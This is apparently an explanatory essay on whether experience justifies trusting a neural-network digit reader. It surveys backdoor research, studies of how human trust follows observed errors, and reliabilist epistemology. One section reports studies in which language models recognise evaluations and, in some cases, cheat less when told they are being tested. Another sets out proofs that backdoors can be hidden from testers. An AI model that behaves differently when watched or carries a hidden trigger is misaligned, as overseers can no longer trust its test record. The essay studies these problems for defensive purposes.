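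Gu and colleagues also built a backdoored network to read American road signs. It classified a real stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network to read Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9 percent on unmarked signs and 61.6 percent on marked ones. Retraining a purchased network for a new task therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor will disappear.

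Looking inside the digit reader revealed some filters in the first layer that appeared to respond only to the mark. The road-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of units in a later layer were active only when the trigger was present. The researchers found these groups by comparing marked signs with unmarked ones, which a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

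More thorough testing may not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any classifier. A tester who only submits inputs and reads the answers has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers. Yet anyone with a secret key can slightly change any input to get the answer they want.

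The proof depends on two assumptions:

- Secure digital signatures exist. These are codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce, and much of internet security relies on them.
- The tester has a realistic amount of computing time. With unlimited time, a tester could simply try every possible input.

This theorem doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden from a customer who examines the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a separate result for certain simple types of network that use randomly chosen features. Even with all the weights and training data, an inspector can't distinguish a tampered network of these types from a clean one in any realistic time, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. They left open whether the same is possible with other popular training methods. Inspection may therefore find backdoors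 that testing cannot, but an inspection that finds none doesn't prove that the network has none.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an inspector can learn a backdoor's hidden rule if the backdoor entered the network only through the labels of its training examples, as in most published attacks on language models. The inspector must know the training method and have as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Training is itself a way of learning the rule from examples, so the inspector can learn it in the same way. If the rule is too hard for the inspector to learn, the attacker couldn't have installed it by this route. In experiments on four language models, no setup produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

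The inspector still needs examples of the trigger, which may be discovered only after an attack. Kaneko's proof also doesn't apply to attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, the methods used in the 2022 proofs.

Gu and colleagues stress the importance of a trustworthy supplier. Having one helps against planted behaviour more than any test of outputs, but the buyer then needs evidence about the supplier. The supplier could prove that it followed an agreed training procedure, using random numbers from the buyer. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this promising when the supplier contributes only computing power. It is much harder when the supplier also designs the training, because the buyer has no procedure of its own to check against.

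For some tasks, a user can get rid of a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add those two results. The u cancels out. Each of the three answers has a 15 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 45 percent, and the final result is right at least 55 percent of the time. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

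The trick works because the answer to one addition follows from the answers to others. The 2024 proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to certain simple functions, including linear functions and polynomials. Handwriting has no obvious rule of this kind, since nobody can work out that one image shows a 7 by asking what other, random images show.

### Systems that can recognise a test

A digit reader gives the same answer to the same image whether it is being tested or reading real mail, because its answer depends only on the image's 784 pixel values and its weights don't change between the two. Test images may look different from real ones, but ordinary training doesn't reward the network for treating them differently.

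A general-purpose language model has many more clues than a digit reader for telling a test from real use. A request may involve an invented company or contain wording from a published benchmark, and the model has probably encountered text about AI testing during its training. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They measured the probability that a model would give a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors.

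These scores show what models can do when asked directly, which may be more than they do unprompted. The scores are also accurate only if the models answered honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. Developers' reports on their models, known as system cards, contain evidence about unprompted recognition. Li and colleagues cite the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which reports that the model's statements about being in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

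A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals in six open models that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to test questions gave no hint that the model had recognised a test, and the signals barely helped predict which responses would. The signals might partly reflect the different style of the test questions, but a response that doesn't mention a test is still poor evidence that the model hasn't recognised one.

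Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. It also cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of a test had limited effect on what they did. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning.

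*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an automated audit, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that used readings of the model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the auditors' judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

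*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. When peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice tried only one added sentence, the most telling of the changes from an earlier post.

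If such an effect is real, it biases the record. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, misbehaves in a share a of those, and misbehaves in a share b of all other cases, including real use. The rate that testers measure is then:

T = r × a + (1 − r) × b

With peralice's two rates of 7 and 34 percent and an assumed r of 80 percent, T is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34, or about 12 percent, while the rate in real use is 34 percent. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this higher rate.

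Unannounced checks help most with this. The random audit of sorted mail is already unannounced, because auditors pick the sample after the machine has sorted the letters. Developers can do something similar by taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having a new model write its own. But Li and colleagues found that even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages, the identity of the original model influenced whether the transcript looked like a test. Developers also cannot wait for real use to show whether a model would take a dangerous action, because by then the harm may be done.

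Several studies that Li and colleagues cite altered a model's internal signals associated with recognising a test and found that safety-related behaviour changed. A tester can therefore also suppress such a signal and see whether the model behaves worse. If it behaves the same, that is some reassurance, although the tester may have suppressed the wrong signal or only part of the right one.

### What inspection adds to the record

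Evidence helps decide between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose one in 100 networks on the market has an undetectable backdoor of the kind in the first theorem. Networks with and without a backdoor are equally likely to sort a million ordinary letters correctly, so after a network does this, the chance that it has a backdoor is still 1 percent. Now suppose an inspection of the weights finds 80 percent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. If the network passes, the chance falls to 0.01 × 0.2 / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99), or about 0.2 percent.

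A defender of trust from experience can reply that inspection also misses things. People looking for shortcuts missed the aeroplane one, and the 2022 proofs include networks whose weights give an inspector no usable evidence. No one knows a real inspection's detection rate as precisely as the 80 percent assumed in this example, and a poor inspection could create false confidence. These are good reasons not to rely on inspection alone. But an inspection that finds only half of all backdoors, again without false alarms, would still cut the risk from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, which the million letters could not do.

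Inspection can also cover the training data. In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses ratings of how reliable the training data and inputs are to work out how far each prediction depends on reliable evidence. It flagged accurate predictions that relied on weights learned from corrupted data. It also detected images with a deliberately added patch, without information about what the patch looked like. The results depend on the quality of the initial ratings, which have to come from outside the system.

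None of these methods measures how often a network is wrong in use. For that, the post office still has to count.

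## How people's trust follows the errors they see

Few users count errors. They act on the impression they form by watching a machine. The argument from experience works only if this impression follows the network's performance, because trust that stays the same when a network gets worse is unwarranted by Jacovi and Miller's test. To check this, researchers show people systems with different error rates and ask for ratings, offer bets or see whose answer people adopt.

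### Rating a digit reader

In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran the two experiments closest to the mail example. They showed 349 people a series of MNIST digits, each with a convolutional network's answer. Participants rated how correct each answer was on a five-point scale, then answered eight questions about their trust in the system.

The network was right about 99 percent of the time, which would have left almost no errors to rate, so the researchers collected real mistakes from several runs and mixed them with right answers in fixed proportions. In the first experiment, 165 people saw 30 digits with an error rate of 3, 30 or 60 percent. In the second, 184 people saw 25 digits with an error rate of 4, 12, 20 or 28 percent.

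Trust was highest in the groups with 3 or 4 percent errors. It was much lower at 30 percent, but hardly lower at 60 percent than at 30. The 4 percent group also rated the system as a whole more correct than the other groups in its experiment did, so a few extra errors were enough to lower people's opinion. The evidence on trust itself was weaker in the second experiment, where the error rate affected answers to only four of the eight questions.

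The percentages make the threshold look more exact than it is. Four percent of 25 digits is one error and 12 percent is three, so the second experiment compared people who saw a single mistake with people who saw several. A network with a true error rate of 4 percent will read 25 digits without a mistake 36 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 percent will do so 78 percent of the time. Even people who strongly dislike errors will therefore often trust the two networks equally if they judge by 25 digits.

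Because nearly everyone can read digits, the participants could also spot each error at once, which many users can't do. Ford and colleagues suggest that this expertise may have made the participants less tolerant of mistakes.

### Errors that an explanation excuses

Some participants also saw three similar images from the network's training data as an explanation of each answer. If the network had read a 6 as a 0, for example, these might be zeros that looked like sixes. The other participants saw three unrelated digits.

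People who saw explanations rated the wrong answers as slightly more correct (1.82 compared with 1.62 in the first experiment, and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the second), though they still clearly disagreed with those answers. The explanations apparently persuaded people that the network's mistakes had some basis, but didn't change their ratings of right answers or their trust in the system.

Even a small effect of this kind could distort a record of errors. A clerk deciding whether a doubtful digit counts as a mistake may be more lenient after seeing the network's examples, so it is safer for the clerk to read the envelope before looking at them.

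*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that accuracy mattered more than explanations. The study measured how far people moved their answers towards a classifier's and away from the truth. The most accurate classifiers all ranked above those with middling accuracy, which all ranked above the worst, whatever explanations came with them.

Explanations had a stronger effect in an older experiment. As Ford and colleagues describe it, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) gave people a program that supposedly detected camouflaged soldiers in 200 pictures. People began to distrust the program as soon as they thought it was making errors, unless they had been told why the errors arose. This kind of explanation may protect trust better than an explanation of a single error because it also covers future errors. But it would reassure people just as much if the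 program were too unreliable to use.

The kind of error also affects trust. For *More Than Accuracy*, Heuer and Breiter (2020) interviewed 15 students and engineers trained in machine learning who had used three object recognition systems with accuracies of 51, 65 and 83 percent. Interviewees minded less when a system mistook a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. By that standard, a digit reader that confuses 4s with 9s would seem better than one that confuses 4s with 0s, even if both misdirect the same number of letters. One engineer said of the first error, "it destroyed my trust". Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common that reaction is.

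### A simple rule for how trust changes

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See wanted people's trust to match what the system can do, which researchers call calibrated trust, and this match has to develop over time. In an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992), people's trust rose steadily while they worked with a system that was 75 to 80 percent efficient. Their trust fell when faults occurred and recovered soon afterwards.

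Yu, Conway and colleagues compared systems of different accuracy in *User Trust Dynamics* and found that failures affect trust more strongly than successes do.

A simple rule can represent this. Let T be a user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.8 means that the user thinks the next answer has an 80 percent chance of being right. A right answer closes a tenth of the gap between T and 1, while a wrong answer removes three tenths of T:

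- After a right answer, the new T is T + 0.1 × (1 − T).
- After a wrong answer, the new T is T − 0.3 × T.

The weights 0.1 and 0.3 are only illustrative. This table follows a user who starts at 0.80 and sees ten answers, the fifth of which is wrong.

| Case | Answer | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.82 |
| 2 | Right | 0.84 |
| 3 | Right | 0.85 |
| 4 | Right | 0.87 |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.61 |
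| 6 | Right | 0.65 |
| 7 | Right | 0.68 |
| 8 | Right | 0.71 |
| 9 | Right | 0.74 |
| 10 | Right | 0.77 |

The machine got nine out of ten answers right, but the user trusts it less than at the start. After the error, the machine would need 11 right answers in a row to bring trust back to 0.87.

Over a long run, trust settles around the level where the rises and falls balance. If the machine is right with probability p, that level is 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3 × (1 − p)). Trust settles around 0.75 for a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, and around 0.97 for one that is right 99 percent of the time. A user who follows this rule therefore underrates every imperfect machine, but underrates a very good one only slightly.

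The rule predicts that trust falls steeply as errors go from rare to occasional, as Ford and colleagues observed. But it also predicts a further fall from 0.44 to 0.18 as the error rate goes from 30 to 60 percent, where they found that trust levelled off.

The rule also makes the order of events matter. Trust would end at 0.83 if the single error in the table came first, and at 0.65 if it came last. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) tested something similar in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. Their 153 participants reviewed 90 images from a simulated face detector that made 18 errors in total. Its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent for some people, fell from 90 to 70 percent for others and stayed at 80 percent for the rest. People noticed the direction of change, but it had no detectable effect on their trust at the end.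 Perhaps their first impressions carried as much weight as recent events, which the rule does not allow for.

### Lasting damage from confident errors

When a system reports its confidence, users have to judge whether its answers are right and also whether they are more likely to be right when its confidence is high.

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions with invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. A simulated AI system answered each question and gave a confidence score. Participants decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents of real money on that decision, and then learned whether they had been correct. The system was normally right 70 percent of the time, with higher confidence when it was right. For one group, it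 answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly, each time with at least 70 percent confidence.

The people who saw these five confident errors bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that never saw them. They also got 78 percent of their decisions about the system's answers right, instead of 89 percent, and won about 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Seeing five right answers with very low confidence lowered people's bets less.

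In a second comparison, the researchers varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. Five lowered them by 1.4 cents, and seven or nine lowered them by no more than five did. More than 25 questions after the five errors, people were still betting 5.3 cents, while those who had seen no errors bet 6.8 cents. Under the simple rule, almost all of the effect would have disappeared by then.

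The bets measure how well people thought they could tell right answers from wrong ones. They don't directly measure trust in the answers, because a participant who was sure that an answer was wrong could also bet 10 cents. The bets are still relevant to mail, because a postmaster relies on the sorting machine's confidence to decide which letters a person should read. A few confident misreadings could undermine that reliance even if the overall error rate stays low.

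Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people afterwards bet less on both types, though their bets fell more for the type with the errors. A clerk who notices the machine misreading crossed sevens may therefore start to doubt its readings of fours as well.

### What people hear and what they see

Users usually hear how accurate a system is before they see any of its answers. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both the accuracy they told people a model had on test data and the accuracy people then observed. The researchers measured how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's, and asked them how much they trusted it. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy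 could depend on the accuracy people observed.

This is good news for the argument from experience, since it means that people don't simply believe what they are told about a system. But a stated accuracy can affect trust in a way that has little to do with how high it is. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more when they saw a statement of its accuracy, even if the statement said 50 percent. Raising the stated figure to 87 percent made fairly little difference. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) also found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the system.

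People can use accuracy figures sensibly if someone has just told them how. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked 196 people to imagine running a company and having to choose a program to read MNIST digits. One program had a test accuracy of 99 percent and a validation accuracy of 80 percent, and the other had 95 and 90 percent. After an explanation of the two terms, participants rated the second program higher. This was the answer the researchers were looking for, because a large gap between the two figures can mean that a program has memorised its examples.

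Newen and colleagues also gave 100 of the participants a visual explanation, a map of the whole dataset that marked the images on which a program was uncertain. These people trusted a program with few uncertain images more than one with many. But the map made people no more satisfied or trusting than figures alone did, and some found its background colours confusing. The study shows that people can tell a better digit reader from a worse one by its description, but it did not test the effect of experience, since no participant used either program.

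### Experience without the right answers

Ford's participants could check every digit themselves, and the people in the betting game learned the right answer each time. Users of an AI assistant often can't do either, because they tend to ask about things they don't know.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

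In the last conversation of one experiment with 420 students, the assistant had to talk them out of a right answer in which they were 95 percent confident on average. Some students had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, and others had not. This table shows how often the assistant succeeded.

| The assistant's first four answers | Students who learned the right answers | Students who did not |
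|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied much more on the assistant with the good record. Among students who didn't learn them, the record made no reliable difference. They relied slightly more on the assistant that had always been wrong, though that could be chance. An experiment with questions on which students were unsure gave the same result. When students didn't learn the right answers, the assistant persuaded 90 percent of them if it had always been right and 89 percent if it had always been wrong.

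The students in that experiment who got no feedback still had some awareness of the errors. They said that the always-wrong assistant had made more incorrect statements than the always-right one, but they didn't act on this.

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation, and relied on it less only when they had evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to begin with little trust and gain more as the assistant proved itself. If people trust a system before it has any record, a good record preserves their trust more than it creates it, because it gives them no reason to withdraw it. A bad record has the same effect if nobody can see the errors.

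The situation was artificial because few real assistants are wrong every time, the researchers had instructed this one to persuade, and five short conversations are not much experience. Current models are also more capable than GPT-4.5. But higher accuracy doesn't give users the missing feedback, and a better model's remaining errors may be harder to notice.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found that people similarly failed to learn how much to trust a medical classifier. Each of 418 people in the UK assessed 15 predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous, without seeing the correct diagnoses. Their trust did not get closer to the classifier's real performance as they went through the cases. The cases they saw affected their judgements more than the introduction did, although a warning about the classifier's limits had some effect.

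Digit reading is therefore a favourable case for trust from experience, because a user who looks at an envelope can tell whether the network read it correctly. But a sorting machine saves work only because nobody looks at most envelopes. Once it is running, the postmaster is in much the same position as the students who never learned the right answers, except when an audit or a complaint reveals one.

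### Too much trust and too little

People who trust a machine more than its reliability justifies may accept wrong answers or fail to notice problems it hasn't flagged, while those who trust it too little may not use it even when it would have helped them.

Excessive trust can reinforce itself, because people check less when they trust more. Suppose a machine misreads 10 percent of letters and its user, at a trust of 0.80, checks only one letter in five. On average, the user notices 2 errors in 100 letters and takes the other 98 answers as right. Under the simple rule, the average change in trust per letter is 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about +0.015, so trust rises. If the user checked every letter, the average change would be 0.90 × 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.8, or −0.006, and trust in the same machine would fall.

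As trust rises, the user checks even fewer letters. At a trust level of 0.95, they might check one in twenty and notice one error in every 200 letters, although the machine makes 20. The record looks better than before only because fewer letters were checked. If the machine then got worse, the user would be slow to find out. A random audit avoids this problem as long as the number of letters checked doesn't depend on how much anyone trusts the machine.

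People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a machine too little after seeing a single error. According to Ford and colleagues' summary, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had seen an automated forecaster make a mistake preferred their own or another person's forecasts, even when the machine was demonstrably better. A person who stops using a machine also stops collecting evidence about it, so they never see the 11 right answers that would restore their trust under the simple rule.

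Distrust can also be dangerous. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 1997 report by Parasuraman and Riley that train operators who distrusted automated alarms switched them off, and accidents increased significantly.

Some jobs may bias people towards distrust. In Honeycutt and colleagues' face detection experiment, people who corrected the system's errors by redrawing boxes on the images rated it less accurate and trusted it less than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone saw the same number of errors, but correcting an error takes effort and probably makes it easier to remember. By the same reasoning, the postal keyers could form a poor opinion of the address reader, since they see only the letters it couldn't read.

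Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan's *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026), a larger version of the study, makes that conclusion less certain. It combined some of the original data with data from new participants and found no significant difference in trust, although people who made corrections were still more likely to think the system had got worse. All groups thought its accuracy had fallen by the third round, although it had stayed at 80 percent. When the researchers replaced faces with the topics of textbook passages, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, people thought accuracy had risen, even though it had again stayed the same. Users' impressions that a machine is getting better or worse are therefore weak evidence that it is.

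### Ratings without risk

One objection to many of these experiments is that nobody was taking a risk. Jacovi and Miller argue that there is no trust to measure unless a bad outcome is possible. Ford's participants lost nothing if the network read a 6 as a 0, and Newen's only imagined buying a digit reader.

The skin lesion study gives some support to this objection. People's ratings of their trust in a prediction correlated at 0.87 with their estimates of its accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ventura and colleagues concluded that participants may not have reliably distinguished between the two. When nothing is at risk, asking people how much they trust a prediction may amount to asking how accurate they think it is.

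The ratings are therefore narrower evidence, but they still bear on whether people perceive a system as trustworthy. Ford and colleagues found that people who can see a digit reader's errors think less of it when it makes more of them, which has to happen for trust to follow performance. This finding doesn't establish whether the same people would rely on the reader to sort their mail.

The betting game comes closer to an answer because its participants could lose money, and there too errors changed what people did. But they could lose at most 10 cents on a question, and they won as much for a right decision as they lost for a wrong one. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that in real use one kind of mistake is often worse than another, since missing a cancer does far more harm than having a doctor examine a scan by hand. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative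 study of how people deal with chatbots' false statements, lists perceived risk and the stakes of a decision among the factors that influence how well trust matches ability. When an error would hurt them, people might check more carefully or abandon a useful system sooner, and we can't tell which from ratings of harmless digits.

With mail, the risk of a letter going astray also falls mainly on the sender and the addressee, not on the postmaster who decides how much to check the machine's work. Even an experiment in which participants bore the consequences of their own mistakes would not reproduce this situation.

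## Whether reliability is enough without understanding

Suppose random audits show that a post office's network reads 99.5 percent of digits correctly, the kind of mail hasn't changed, and nobody has planted a backdoor. The network reads the code on an envelope as 14214, and the postmaster believes it. The postmaster can point to the audits but can't explain how the network recognised any of the digits. Whether the belief is justified is a dispute about what justifies a belief, so auditing more letters won't settle it.

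### Beliefs from a reliable process

According to reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A process is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. For example, people are justified in believing most of what they see, although few could explain how the brain recognises a tree. By this standard, the postmaster's belief is justified too.

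*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) contrasts reliabilism with the demand for transparency. On the transparency view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it and the person has reason to accept that account.

Networks rarely meet this demand because they are opaque. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the parts of it that matter for justifying the result. In practice, nobody can go through a digit reader's calculations line by line, as a mathematician can with a proof. A network with 635,000 weights does about that many multiplications for each digit, which would take a person more than a week at one per second without sleeping.

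Humphreys thought that computations are opaque because they need to run fast, and that one slow enough for a person to follow would be transparent. This seems doubtful for a trained network. A clerk who spent a week checking the arithmetic by hand would know that the machine had multiplied correctly, but not why those weights make it classify this image as a 7.

Reliabilists can accept a network they don't understand, since they judge a process by how often it gets things right. But "mostly true" is a low standard, and a digit reader that got four digits in ten wrong would still meet it. Reliabilism has no rule for how reliable a process must be before anyone acts on its results.

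### Evidence beyond the track record

In 2018, Durán and Nico Formanek developed computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for computer simulations. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply it to medicine. They argue that doctors can be justified in believing an algorithm's results even if they can't follow how it works, as long as they have evidence that it is reliable. They take four kinds of evidence, called reliability indicators, from the earlier paper. The last column of this table applies them to mail.

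| Indicator | Question to settle | Example for a digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Does the program compute correctly, and do its results match observations? | Run the code on cases with known answers, then on real envelopes |
| Robustness analysis | Do the results reflect the subject or quirks of the model? | Change the lighting or the position of the digit and see whether the answer changes |
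| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | How well have these methods of design and programming worked before? | Look at how similar networks did in cheque readers |
| Expert knowledge | Do people who know the subject approve of the design and the results? | Have postal engineers and experienced keyers review the machine's work |

Only the third indicator resembles experience, and it mainly concerns methods that many projects have tried, not the outputs of one machine. A postmaster who has only watched the machine sort letters has little of this evidence.

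Durán writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". He means that it is a propensity, which is how well the algorithm would do over a suitable range of cases, including ones that haven't come up yet. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but luck or easy cases can make it misleading. For example, someone who guesses between two answers will get ten in a row right about once in a thousand attempts, and will do no better than chance on the next ten.

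Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still holds that the network's output doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that don't show in a face, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about crime.

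A defender of track records could reply that the score measured the wrong thing. It showed how well the network matched the labels in one collection of photographs, so it would already fail Jacovi and Miller's requirement that a measure represent the contract. That seems right, but only someone who knows something about crime can see that the measure is wrong. Testing on more photographs from the same source would not reveal the error. Digit reading avoids the problem because writers and readers have agreed which marks count as a 7, and the labels record that agreement.

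Computational reliabilism has no rule for combining its indicators. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, warn that people who have only a few indicators for a system may give them too much weight. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, add that a history of use and the approval of experts are informative only in a field with settled standards, and that machine learning often disrupts those standards. For example, people dispute how far judges should rely on algorithmic estimates of risk. Where standards are unsettled, the theory may presuppose the standards it was meant to provide. The post office has less of this problem, since two or three readers and a directory can usually establish the right code for an envelope.

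Humphreys raised the different objection that some errors are too serious for a high success rate to make up for. Suppose a face recognition program has always identified the right suspect and then picks out an innocent person. Its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys would no longer call it reliable. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the indicators was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

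He discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. The horizontal velocity was too large a number for the space the program had set aside for it. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the code, would have found the mistake.

This example supports Durán's reply but counts against trusting software because it has worked. The software had worked on Ariane 4, and only someone who knew how it stored numbers could have seen why that record wouldn't carry over to Ariane 5. Humphreys's objection matters less for mail, where no single misreading is a disaster. Even so, if a digit reader read a clear 1 as an 8, an engineer would have good reason to look for a fault, however rare such errors were.

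### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. Ratti and Zuchowski's *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* discusses London's (2019) influential argument that medicine has long coped with this kind of opacity and that AI can learn from its methods. Much of what doctors know about drugs consists of associations between a treatment and a result, with little theory behind them. A network likewise finds associations between pixels and labels. Doctors can still rely on a drug after randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives it.

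Ratti and Zuchowski use the comparison as a source of ideas for testing AI, without claiming it proves that the same tests will work. They stress that a trial produces information as well as a drug, because a substance is a useful medicine only at certain doses, for certain patients and for certain purposes. The equivalent for a network is a description of who can use it, with what equipment and on what data, how its developers measured its performance, and what they intended it for. By this standard, describing a digit reader only as "99.5 percent accurate" leaves out information people need to use it properly.

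Researchers have already tested AI in this way. In a Swedish trial that Ratti and Zuchowski describe, researchers randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by radiologists using an AI system. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026, covering about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. This is good evidence for using the system even if no radiologist can explain how it recognises a tumour.

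London's comparison is a strong argument against demanding an explanation in every case, but it gives much less support to the argument from experience. Doctors need randomised trials because experience misleads them. Many patients recover whatever they take, so a doctor who remembers the recoveries may wrongly credit the pill. A post office doesn't need a comparison group, because the envelope shows what the right answer was. But doctors can rely on a tablet containing the same ingredients next year, whereas a post office's supplier can replace its network overnight.

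### Whether an explanation would settle the matter

Guidotti and colleagues (2019), whom Durán and Pozzi quote, expect transparent systems to increase trust because people could always find out the reasons for a decision. Durán and Jongsma object that explanations of a network usually come from a second program, such as one that draws a heatmap, and users need a reason to trust that program too. If they need a third program to explain the second, they will need a fourth to explain the third, and so on without end. Grote and colleagues add that leading explanation methods can disagree with one another and that attackers can fool these methods.

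This regress is less damaging than it looks. Testing has the same problem, since somebody has to check the people who check the answers, and in practice a post office stops at a third reader. People can also test an explanation by changing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a Ferrari. Durán and Jongsma propose transparency as an additional reliability indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

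According to Durán and Jongsma, Rudin (2019) wants to exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine and use interpretable models instead, rather than try to explain black boxes. They reply that she assumes, without showing, that interpretable models would still do what people want AI to do.

The regress doesn't affect a model that is simple enough to read directly, but a simple model loses some accuracy, and how much depends on the task. On MNIST, a classifier that only weighs raw pixels has one set of weights for each digit, which an engineer can display as ten pictures. But it makes more than seven times as many errors as the 800-unit network, and no post office would accept that for the sake of a readable model. If a lender bases its decisions on a dozen facts about each applicant, a short formula might do almost as well as a network, and the lender can build both to check.

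### Which inputs count

A digit reader cannot succeed on all possible images, because most of them look like static and have no right answer. If reliability required that, no network could justify any belief. If reliability were judged on the current image alone, calling the network reliable would mean only that it had read that image correctly.

Buijsman (2023), as summarised by Grote and colleagues, suggests counting cases similar to the present one, over a range wide enough that success isn't an accident. Both the inputs and the answers should be similar. If the network reads a digit as a 7, the relevant cases are similar images that it also reads as 7s, together with similar images that really are 7s.

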